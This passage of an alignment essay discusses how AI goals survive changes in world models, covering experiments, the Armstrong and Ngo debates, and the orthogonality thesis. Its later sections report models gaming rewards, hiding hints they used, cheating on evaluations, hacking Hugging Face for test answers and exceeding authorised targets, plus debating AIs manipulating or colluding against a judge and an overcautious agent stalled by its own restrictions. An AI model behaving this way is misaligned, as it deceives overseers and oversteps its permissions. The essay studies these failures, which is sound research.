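Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since a lesson from one case may well apply to the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against strange inputs by improving the agent's environment, or by having the agent detect when that environment becomes unfamiliar. Guarding against bad updates requires changing how the agent learns. He agreed that the remedies after a failure, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same in both cases. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do for itself while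 it stayed on.

Holtman's own way to prevent bad updates is to define the reward only on features that every later model will keep, such as sensor readings and motor commands. This would keep the goal defined, but the goal would again be about signals, and an agent could satisfy it by holding a photograph in front of its camera.

Armstrong's reply is convincing about the final step, in which an agent that has found two readings of its goal asks a person to choose between them. The agent can do this whether the conflict came from a strange object or a new theory. The reply is less convincing about how the agent finds those readings. The shapes of the cats and dogs were already in the pictures, but an agent that replaces atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons has to construct a counterpart of "carbon" before it has any readings to compare. A test with only strange inputs doesn't show whether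 an agent can construct one.

Experiments also give some reason for doubt. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares changes to different components of a learning problem and finds that the ranking of methods depends on which component changed. An agent may therefore handle one kind of change well and another badly.

### What the experiments changed

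Holtman points out that in most learning systems, from AIXI to ordinary neural networks, the set of features never formally changes, because learning changes only numerical values. The table below uses a looser standard, which is more useful for comparing experiments. An agent's features count as changed if it began to make predictions using distinctions it lacked when it got its goal.

| Test | What changed | Did the agent's features change? | Human help | Is the method public? |
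|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (de Blanc) | The model gained a fifth cell | Yes, but de Blanc supplied both models | None | Yes |
| Birds, digits and vehicles (Lee and colleagues) | Features that went together in training came apart | Not separately; the network learned from old and new images together | A few labels | Yes |
| Tanks and forests (Leask and colleagues) | Brightness became a poor guide to tanks | Unclear; a second classifier learned from the new photographs | A choice based on two images | No |
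| CoinRun with ACE (Armstrong and colleagues) | The coin moved | Unclear, because the algorithm is proprietary | None, or one choice between two images | No |
| Lavaland (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | New terrain appeared | No | None after the designer stated a reward | Yes |
| CoinRun with a supervisor (Trinh and colleagues) | The coin moved | No | Help from the supervisor on request | Yes |

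De Blanc's corridor is the only test that clearly involves a changed model, and it is very small. The agent didn't learn the new model from experience, and it could see when it had reached its goal. In most of the other tests, the goal's intended target was visible from the start. Every training level of CoinRun contained a coin, and overlooking the coin is a different problem from discovering that coins are made of something more basic.

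Image tests also become less informative over time, since a large model may have seen similar cases in training. Armstrong concludes in *Value generalisation theory of change* that experimenters have to control the information and methods a system can use, as well as design the test carefully.

### A test that would count

A better experiment could use rubes and bleggs. Suppose experimenters train robots to put rubes in a bin. During training, every red object is a cube containing palladium, and every blue object is an egg containing vanadium. The robots' cameras are blurred, so they can distinguish colours but not shapes. The experimenters write down which interpretation of the goal they intend, such as "collect palladium", but don't reveal it to the robots. After training, they stop rewarding the robots for sorting.

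The robots then get sharp cameras, scales and the new task of predicting which objects will roll, sink or glow. To do this well, they have to learn about shape and metal. The experimenters check that the robots' predictions depend on these new features and no longer on colour. Finally, the experimenters send red eggs, blue cubes and cubes with the wrong metal down the conveyor belt and record what each robot puts in the bin.

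Other robots would have sharp cameras and scales from the start, so they would meet strange objects without any change in their features. A method that worked equally well for both kinds of robot would support Armstrong's view that one can treat the two problems alike. If it worked only for robots that had good sensors all along, success in games like CoinRun would be weak evidence about ontological crises. A harder version of the test would replace the cameras with X-ray sensors. "Red" would then have no counterpart among the robots' inputs, just as "type 6" had none in the nuclear model.

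The training may contain no evidence about which reading is right. If the experimenters pick one of four equally good readings at random, an unaided robot will be right a quarter of the time on average, whatever method it uses. The scoring should therefore include separate credit for noticing the conflict and asking about it. Two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one reading out of four. To test whether a robot can choose correctly by itself, the experimenters would have to leave it a clue, such as an invoice for palladium.

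A commenter on Armstrong's proposal compared a change of model to a person's surprise, and a splintered goal to feeling torn. The experiment could treat wrong predictions as the counterpart of surprise, and a high score on Armstrong's measure of splintering as the counterpart of feeling torn. Either could easily occur without the other here, because how an object rolls or sinks doesn't depend on what the bin is for.

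### Recent work that comes close

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain all these steps. The nearest ones use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player isn't told the objective and has to infer both the rules and what counts as winning. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. It has to decide which patches of colour are objects.

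In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent that revises its ontology as it plays games. It turns each grid into a list of objects with types and properties, and writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. It keeps less certain ideas as notes in English. It also counts how often each effect has followed a given action on a given type of object in a given context. The agent assumes that the games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different effects, its model must lack a distinction.

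The agent measures this with

q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n), η = H(q) / log m

Here C(e) is the number of times effect e followed, n is the total number of trials, m is the number of possible effects and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value of η runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent clicks on blue tiles ten times, and five of them flip while five do nothing. Then q is ½ for each effect and η is 1. The agent looks for a feature that would explain the difference and finds that a tile flips only if it is next to a red one. This splits the trials into two groups of five, each with consistent results, and η falls to 0.59 in each group. With 50 consistent trials in each group, η would be 0.14.

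With Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model, the agent scored 78.40% on the public games, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8 alone. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. Removing the part that tracks uncertainty about effects lowered the agent's score by about 20 percentage points.

This is a real change of ontology, and the agent also revises its goal, which it represents as a yes-or-no condition on the objects it has identified. The program has to reproduce every reward the agent has received so far, and the agent rewrites the program when it doesn't. The game therefore corrects a mistaken goal as it would any other mistaken prediction. The diamond agent would get no such correction if it misjudged carbon-14.

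The experiment would be much more informative if Courtis and colleagues recorded which goal their agent sets at the start of each level, before any reward arrives, because later levels can introduce new kinds of object. Only levels that change the objects but keep the old goal would count, since a game's designers may also change what it takes to win.

Other recent work covers single steps. *OntoAct* (2026) describes an agent that acts in worlds with altered rules, for example where an action has different prerequisites. The agent had the best average results across seven such worlds. One rival system learned conditions so restrictive that it could no longer make plans and kept waiting, the kind of paralysis that critics of cautious agents worry about. Here too, the agent's reward stayed defined when the rules changed.

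*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) instructs a language model to describe its goal at the start and keep it for the whole task. The model may make a general goal more specific once it sees the relevant object, so that "a cup" becomes a particular cup on the table. This is a rule for reinterpreting a goal, but it assumes that the object is clearly a cup.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures whether human concepts inside a robot's world model survive when the model adapts to a changed environment. One design trains the model to represent named concepts, such as "bowl", "wine glass" and "grasped". Before adaptation, this model detected whether the concepts were present with an average accuracy of 91.9%. After adaptation, it preserved its representations of them far better than a standard model did. This is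 useful when a concept should stay the same, but if the concept has splintered, an unchanged representation may be a sign that the model has failed to detect the problem.

### Do ordinary words pick out the right concepts?

In these experiments, the goal is usually a reward or a program. Designers can instead give a language model its goal in English, which might remove much of the difficulty. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made an early version of this argument in response to *The Pointers Problem*. He thought an advanced AI would probably understand very well what people mean by English words, and what a smarter version of those people would want the words to refer to. He asked why that would not solve the problem.

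Wentworth answered that the AI also has to do what people mean. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person has in mind, it has no reason to avoid a design with bad side effects if the person is unlikely to notice them before pressing the button.

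Ngo agreed but regarded this as a separate problem. If an English sentence can pick out the right variables, the remaining task is to make the AI care about them, which Ngo called the motivation problem. Researchers can work on that problem without worrying about concepts like ghosts.

Alignment researcher Adam Shimi objected that Ngo had asserted without argument that words would pick out the right variables. An AI might have a deep theory of fusion generators that leaves out most details of their construction, while the person's concept of a generator includes safety guidelines. Physicists have also used words such as "gravity" and "electricity" for rather different things in successive theories.

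Wentworth added that "finding" the variables could mean either that they exist somewhere inside the AI or that people know which ones they are and can use them in a training signal. He thought Ngo had argued only for the first.

Ngo replied that this makes the problem depend on how the AI gets its motives. He imagined several aliens. One obeys any command it understands, so an English phrase is enough. Another learns from rewards, so it needs labelled examples. A third acquires human values only through brain surgery, so the surgeon has to identify the right neurons. Wentworth thought these were all essentially the same problem, because in each case someone has to specify what they want and nothing else.

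A later commenter thought language models had more or less settled the question. If someone asks a robot controlled by such a model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table. It doesn't look for other butter further away, or turn the universe into computers to be more certain of success.

This dispute is partly about where to draw the line between one problem and the next. On the factual question, language models have largely shown Ngo to be right about ordinary words, since a designer can write "the butter on the table" without knowing which numbers inside the model represent butter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also mentions research by Starace (2023) that gives other agents their tasks in natural language, with the aim of making them generalise towards the intended goal.

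The SmartVault case is harder because people's ordinary use of the sentence "the diamond is in the room" fits both the direct translator and the human simulator, so we can't tell from a model's command of English which of the two is producing its answers. Shimi's objection also applies mainly to AIs whose models of the world go far beyond ours, and we can infer little about those from experience with butter.

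### Armstrong's claim about strong generalisation

In August 2026, Armstrong argued that language models still lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people pursue their aims in novel situations without losing track of what is happening. On his account, models recombine a vast amount of training data in clever ways, and their users supply the missing abilities. This would explain why experts get much more out of a model than amateurs do, and why models can do very well on benchmarks but less well in practice.

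The first two stages of his research plan, recognising an unfamiliar situation and finding the concepts that apply, match his account of how people extend their values. People then weigh those concepts against each other. He thinks language models are good at this weighing because they can draw on a lot of moral philosophy. But the result depends on the description of the situation, which can make a loving relationship sound like slavery if it leaves out the central facts and dwells on minor ones.

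Armstrong illustrated this with an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version, in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener says that the fellow fits the definition. Claude agreed with the second listener. It recognised the similarity to the story of Diogenes and remarked that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird, but it never considered that the "fellow" might be one.

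This is one answer to one prompt, with no human answers for comparison. Armstrong accepts that the prompt is misleading and says it is meant to be, because AIs will encounter descriptions that are wrong by accident or by design. Still, "he" and "fellow" suggest a person, and many human readers would probably make the same assumption. Assuming a person also seems the safer mistake, since treating a chicken as human does less harm than the reverse. A better test would give many such stories to people and models and compare how often each asks for more detail.

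One commenter objected that the model had been given very little information. The commenter estimated that the phrase "a featherless biped" carries about 83 bits, far less than a person gets by looking at the chicken. Armstrong replied that a model with a system for describing scenes could pass this test, but that such systems will fail in other situations. As evidence, he said that self-driving cars still need human oversight because they can't handle novel situations consistently. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, with staff who can help remotely, so the example can support either view. Armstrong remarked that each side can treat the evidence as strong confirmation of its view.

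Another commenter thought models generalise worse than humans, but that many people exaggerate the gap. The commenter thought household robots would be a better test than most benchmarks, because homes constantly present new situations and developers have less training data for them. The commenter added that an AI whose abilities generalise well may still have values that don't, and Armstrong strongly agreed.

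One commenter was more optimistic because language models learn from human writing. If they pick up human character along with human knowledge, their values should extend about as far as ours do, and they should become uncertain where people would. But they might also pick up the human tendency to behave less well when no one is watching, and later training could make things worse.

### Learning new games without instructions

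ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of the factual part of Armstrong's claim because its games are new to the models and come without instructions. The early scores below come from Zeng and colleagues, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports the 100% in November.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
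|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. Much of the difference between the two columns therefore seems to come from memory.

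In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models need huge amounts of data for every new situation. In another test, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code and faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat, and later added a model of the patrols, whose predictions it checked against what happened. These are model refinements in Armstrong's sense, although the network's weights stay the same. Holtman could still say that, formally, the network's features never changed.

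Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and says the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and aren't as open-ended as the real world. Even so, the results are strong evidence that current models can form and revise concepts in unfamiliar settings.

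The tests barely address the part about values, because a game shows the player when it has completed a level. A player that misunderstands the goal gets no reward and can try something else. Armstrong had written that if AIs began to generalise strongly, explicit work on values would become more urgent.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

A model can understand a concept and still learn to pursue something else. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models, in which a model is trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A. The labels contain no errors, but the model learns to choose answers by position instead of correctness. This change also appears on data outside the training set.

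The same paper cites experiments by Young (2026), who gave reasoning models misleading hints about the answers to questions. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its final answer did not. The opposite happened in only 0.5%. At least in the first group, the model had detected the hint but didn't report it to the user.

Further training on a narrow subject can also make a language model misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this effect alongside goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have produced it by training models on harmful advice, examples of models gaming their rewards, and even unpopular tastes in art and design. The training probably changes what the models are disposed to do, rather than making them forget what "harm" means.

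Similar problems occur without specially designed training. A commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had failed to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so widely. The commenter also mentioned a more capable model that had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find the answers to a test.

Models' conduct can also improve quickly. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and tests whether the model goes beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

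That improvement may not carry over to other situations, or even to the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. But he also quotes a benchmark of professional tasks on which the model scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

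None of these figures shows whether a model misunderstood what people want or disregarded it. An experimenter could test this by first asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether a user would accept a certain shortcut, then giving it a task where the shortcut is tempting. If the model wrongly says the user would accept it, it has extended a concept badly, and better concept extrapolation might help. If it correctly says the user would object but takes the shortcut anyway, it has the right concept, and the designers face what Ngo called the motivation problem.

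## Whether the proposals presuppose a solved alignment target

To score a test like that, an experimenter must already know what the user would accept. A similar worry applies to every proposal for carrying a goal into a new model of the world. If a method can interpret a goal correctly only with help from someone who knows what the goal should be, it may be assuming what its designers wanted it to provide, the alignment target (the goal or standard that designers want an AI to follow).

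### What the charge could mean

Critics who call these methods circular may mean any of three things, and some are much more damaging than others.

A method would be useless if it needed the complete correct goal, stated in the terms of the new model, before it could start. Programmers who could define diamond for every arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons would give the agent that definition instead.

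A method might instead need enough examples or answers to single out the right reading. No method can avoid this entirely. When two readings fit the training data equally well, as with Kosoy's two hypotheses about carbon-14, only the prior or new information about what people want can favour one of them. People can often recognise the right reading without being able to define the goal, just as they can recognise a chair without defining one, so this requirement isn't circular. It may not take many answers either, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among 1,024 equally likely readings if someone can find the right questions.

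Finally, a method might need a standard for judging which continuation of a goal is better. De Blanc's standard was a close match between the two models' predictions, and Arbital's was that the agent should still care about a thing after learning what it consists of. A standard is much less than a complete goal, but choosing one is still a value judgement. If the standard is wrong, more examples may not help, because the agent will draw the wrong lesson from them.

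### What each method needs

| Method | What it takes as given | What decides between readings |
|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's matching of models | A complete utility function on the old model | How well the models' predictions match |
| Kosoy's fixed base model | A reward function on the base model | Observations where they can, otherwise the starting probabilities |
| Armstrong's measure of splintering | A training reward and a list of candidates | Nothing; it registers a conflict, using a measure of simplicity |
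| ACE in CoinRun | Training rewards and unrewarded images | One answer from a person, or an average |
| Natural latents | Two models that make the same predictions | Nothing; the theorem doesn't involve a goal |
| Inverse reward design | A prior over rewards that includes the right one | The designer's stated reward, then caution |
| Asking for help | A mentor who acts safely | The mentor |

None of these methods needs the complete goal stated in the new model's terms. De Blanc's procedure comes closest because it needs a complete utility function, though only for the old model. It cannot check whether that function captures the intended goal. If the diamond agent's programmers forgot to exclude neopentane, the agent would still count neopentane as diamond after a perfect translation into the nuclear model.

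People contributed more to ACE's result in CoinRun than the single bit it needed from them. One answer was enough because ACE had already narrowed the possibilities to two, using rewards from training levels that people had designed around a coin. The person who answered also had to know that the goal was the coin. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that, in the similar test with smiling faces and written words, having only two candidates reflects a human judgement about which features are important.

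Inverse reward design requires the right reward to be among the candidates it considers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The prior determines how it values anything the training didn't cover.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true rewards can come from a different space than the rewards a designer can state, so a designer could write a crude reward while the robot considered subtler ones. But the robot would still need a prior over the subtler ones. If that prior leaves out the right reward, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the others, so the robot may become very confident in a wrong reward.

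The natural latent theorem doesn't use a goal, so it can't assume the right one. Someone still has to choose which concepts an AI should care about. *The Plan − 2025 Update* treats this choice as a separate step. Once researchers understand an AI's concepts, they would look through them for a good alignment target. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues similarly argue that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values.

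A commenter on the 2025 update thinks Wentworth and Lorell need to be much more concrete about the goal they have in mind. The commenter thinks it would have to be an indirect goal such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The commenter doubts that an AI would learn this concept without being taught it, or that engineers could then direct the AI's planning towards it.

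An agent that asks for help passes the problem to its mentor. The guarantees that Plaut and colleagues prove compare the agent with its mentor, so they provide little assurance if the mentor can't recognise a catastrophe. Some researchers hope to strengthen human overseers with other AIs, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Armstrong objects that if only one AI can win, each has a reason to manipulate the judge, and otherwise they can collude.

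### Extending values without a finished morality

Armstrong doesn't think people need a finished target before they can extend their values. In the AXRP interview, he says there is no true essence of human value for a method to reach, because people have only pieces of values that apply to different real and imagined situations, and these pieces contradict each other when anyone tries to make them precise. He concludes that theory can't show in advance that alignment must succeed or that it must fail.

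One of Armstrong's examples is equality before the law. People have strong feelings about fairness, but these change depending on how someone tells the story. Societies built the fairly simple concept of legal equality from these feelings, and it still allows a great deal of inequality. Armstrong counts it as a successful extension, even though the concept didn't exist beforehand and he thinks that people who discarded it and started again from the same feelings might end up with something quite different.

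If many extensions would be acceptable, an AI needs less information to find one. For example, if 256 of the 1,024 readings are acceptable, two well-chosen answers could be enough instead of ten. Armstrong gives the example of balancing liberty against freedom from pain, where he thinks many different trade-offs would lead to very good worlds.

An AI also doesn't have to settle every case in advance. Legal equality has been easy to extend partly because a clear line separates humans from other species. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers and had not valued some of the things we value. People would have had to decide what equal rights meant for Neanderthals, a question nobody has to settle in our world.

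In August 2026, Armstrong added that an AI assistant mostly needs the ethics of its role. It should follow the law, serve the person it works for without defrauding or deceiving anyone, and ask when it is unsure. He thinks people can agree on these norms while disagreeing about moral theory, and that an AI good at extending values would need only a short list of principles. He compares such an AI to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who agrees to throw a ring into the fires of Mount Doom and does not need to be warned against renaming his house "Mount Doom" and using the fireplace.

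Armstrong's other arguments from the same month seem to weaken this defence. He argues that human values are underdefined across possible futures and, in *Value generalisation theory of change*, that alignment probably can't be divided into smaller, simpler parts. He illustrates this with the proposal that an AI should follow the feedback of a reliably informed, uncoerced person.

An AI could give someone perfectly accurate information by listing the future positions of atoms, but they would learn nothing from it. It has to summarise, and so judge which details matter. Armstrong asks whether the AI should mention the suffering of insects or language models. If it has concluded that insects feel pain, it also has to decide whether to rely on that conclusion or explain its reasoning.

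Coercion is just as hard to define. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion. But a parent whose child really was in danger would want the AI to say "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain." The parent would not want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let it develop when it could have stepped in sooner. The definition of informed feedback therefore depends on views about animal minds, family and the use of power. Armstrong concludes that defining informed feedback safely for all possible futures would essentially involve solving alignment.

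The norms of an assistant's role have the same weakness, because "don't deceive" and "ask when unsure" both depend on what it means to inform someone properly. By custom, people mostly agree on what that means for an assistant that pays invoices, but not for an AI that is redesigning an economy. Armstrong's defence is therefore much stronger for the assistants he hopes to sell than for the very powerful AIs he worries about.

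The claim that alignment can't be divided weakens the objection that the proposals are circular. If finding the target and extending it are parts of one task, critics can't insist that designers finish the first part before starting the second. The proposals would then not be circular, but designers would still have to do both parts.

Designers would still have to know whether they had succeeded. A commenter on *Value generalisation 2* asks how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answers that designers could test, and to some extent prove, that the AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. This replaces the missing target with a human standard. Designers need some such standard because, according to Armstrong, they can test a model's predictions against the world but have no ground truth for testing values.

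Armstrong borrows an idea from numerical integration, in which a computer follows a curve in many small steps. He says that a good method of extending values would limit the total error as well as the error at each step. Mathematicians can sometimes do this without knowing the right answer in advance. If each step adds an error of at most δ and enlarges earlier errors by at most a fraction a, the error after n steps is at most

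δ((1 + a)ⁿ − 1) / a

With δ at 1% and ten steps, the limit is about 10% if a is close to zero, but 113% if a is 0.5. To apply this to values, designers would need a way to measure the error in each small extension and a reason to believe that early mistakes don't grow. Armstrong has published neither.

### When people have no settled answer

A human standard is least useful where people don't know what they think. Suppose an AI's goal is to prevent human suffering, and someone creates the first uploads, which are working copies of people's minds in a computer. The AI has to know whether uploads count as human. Armstrong's list of cases that would blur our moral categories also includes imperfect uploads, hive minds, mixtures of humans and language models, and human-like minds designed to have inhuman preferences.

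In CoinRun, the right answer existed before anyone asked the question. But many people have no settled view about whether an upload counts, so their answer may depend on how the AI describes one. Suppose 80% say an upload counts when the AI describes a neighbour whose mind now runs on different hardware, but only 30% say so when it describes a program that produces reports of pain, though neither description is false. If people had no view before the AI asked, their answers aren't evidence of what the goal meant all along, because the AI helped create the target by asking about it.

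The AI may also have a reason to use the description under which uploads don't count, because it could then score well without spending much of its effort protecting them. Armstrong argues that good motives towards people as they are now wouldn't prevent this. People don't yet have criteria for pressure or trickery in some future situations, so an AI could push them towards an answer without doing anything they would currently call a trick.

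Armstrong distinguishes between preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail and preferences that are fundamentally undefined. More feedback helps in the first case, but in the second, an AI that keeps asking may only be measuring the effects of its own questions. It could try to tell the cases apart by asking the same question in several fair ways, of different people and at different times. Stable answers would suggest that people already had a view, although they might also mean that everyone had heard the same bad argument.

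An answer that people create can still be a good one. When a court rules on a kind of case that lawmakers didn't foresee, it partly makes new law, and people may accept the ruling because they accept the court. An AI could similarly leave the status of uploads to a public process, and do nothing irreversible to them in the meantime. It would then need a standard for fair processes instead of a position on uploads. People could supply that standard more easily because they have long experience of judging trials and elections, but they have no experience of a participant far more persuasive than any lawyer.

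### What follows for the orthogonality thesis

A method that keeps a good goal on its target might do the same for a bad one. Armstrong accepts that some people have bad values and that aligning an AI with those values would be harmful. De Blanc's formula for choosing the translation φ compares the two models' predictions and doesn't contain the utility function U. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible therefore gets the same φ as one that wants people to be happy. If such a procedure worked in general, it would be good evidence for the orthogonality thesis.

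*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* credits the orthogonality thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and supports it with examples of eminent scientists who behaved terribly, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. These examples suggest that intelligence has little effect on people's ethics. They are weaker evidence about AIs, whose models of the world could differ from one another far more than people's do.

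Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that pairing intelligence with a goal brings no extra difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue the goal. One way to express the strong form is

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

where K is the length of the shortest program for each. Ontological crises could add another term, for the instructions the agent needs to carry its goal into better models. If these instructions are short for every goal, the strong form survives. If they are short for energy but enormous for honour, highly intelligent agents that pursue honour will be harder to build.

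Supporters of the thesis often argue that an agent won't change its final goal because the change would be a mistake by the standard of that goal. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, argues that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself may well change its final goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a response from a computer scientist, adds that on Totschnig's account the AI's values would control such changes.

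The usual argument that an agent will reject a mistaken new goal can fail in an ontological crisis. To reject the new goal, the agent must use its old goal to score the futures that the new one would lead to, which it can't do if the old goal is undefined in its new model. For example, "count type-6 atoms" gives the diamond agent no way to compare a goal that includes carbon-14 with one that excludes it.

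Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that few goals are sure to survive changes in an AI's model of the world. He imagines an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the only goals we can currently program and guarantee to stay well defined are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or arrangements of particles. He knows of no such goal that is also desirable, and he thinks a superintelligent AI with one could pursue it better by eliminating us. If he is right, the goals we can guarantee to be stable exclude most of those that people would want an AI to have.

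Yudkowsky replied to Tegmark that the AI's utility function could stay the same after it stopped believing in souls. The AI might base most of its actions on improbable scenarios in which hidden souls exist, just as the diamond agent chose its improbable gram. Yudkowsky agreed that an agent must be able to apply its utility function to its model. This requirement rules out most chaotic functions, but not "make lots of paperclips". He also advised against stating goals in the terms of current physics, which could be slightly wrong. This is a strong objection to Tegmark's guarantee, since Aristotle's natural motions were also part of physics. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) lists Tegmark's argument as one of four possible weaknesses of the theory behind the thesis. The others are self-referential contradictions, moral realism and the messiness of human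 motivation.

Whether the souls example counts against the thesis depends on what it means to have a goal. The AI still has a definite function and can act on it intelligently, but its goal doesn't refer to anything. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, and ask whether a given goal language can express all the behaviours of interest. If an agent's goal language changes with its model, "any goal" may mean different things before and after the agent learns.

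*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) makes a more direct case against fixed goals. It suggests that people get through major changes in their worldview because they hold many perspectives rather than a single utility function. These perspectives compete and merge, and people's values shift in the process. If this is the only way to survive such changes, an AI capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, and one that rigidly kept the goal of making paperclips couldn't make the discoveries that would make it dangerous. The essay says this may not be very reassuring, because a dangerous AI could first drift to some other alien goal.

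The weak point is the assumption that there is no other way. One AI that made major discoveries while keeping an arbitrary goal would refute it. Yudkowsky also points out that if aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make many.

The obliqueness thesis is an intermediate view on which greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. On this view, paperclips are most relevant at around the human level of intelligence and become a less natural thing to care about as an agent's model of the world improves. Its main proponent would give up this part of the argument if someone found a satisfactory way to translate old goals into new models.

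Armstrong hopes to build what he calls a pre-aligned AI, whose moral concepts are tied to its factual ones so that its morality improves as it learns and becomes more intelligent. Such an AI wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because other designers could build an equally intelligent AI without that connection.

To establish the strong form, its supporters would need a method that carries arbitrary goals through several changes of model, strange ones as easily as familiar ones. They could test it on the sorting robots by giving some the goal of collecting palladium and others the goal of collecting "grue" objects. Both groups would have to keep their goals and learn equally well.

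Opponents would need to show that some goals can't survive a change in the agent's world model, or survive only in agents that learn badly. A few failed translations wouldn't be enough, since a better method might succeed. Natural latents may offer a starting point, because the theorem about them shows which variables are sure to translate, but it doesn't show that goals about other variables must fail. Even if those goals did fail, the goal of making paperclips would probably survive, because a paperclip keeps its shape over time and is recognisable from many angles. One person's private suffering may leave hardly any trace, so a narrower range of stable goals could include making paperclips and exclude preventing some kinds of suffering.
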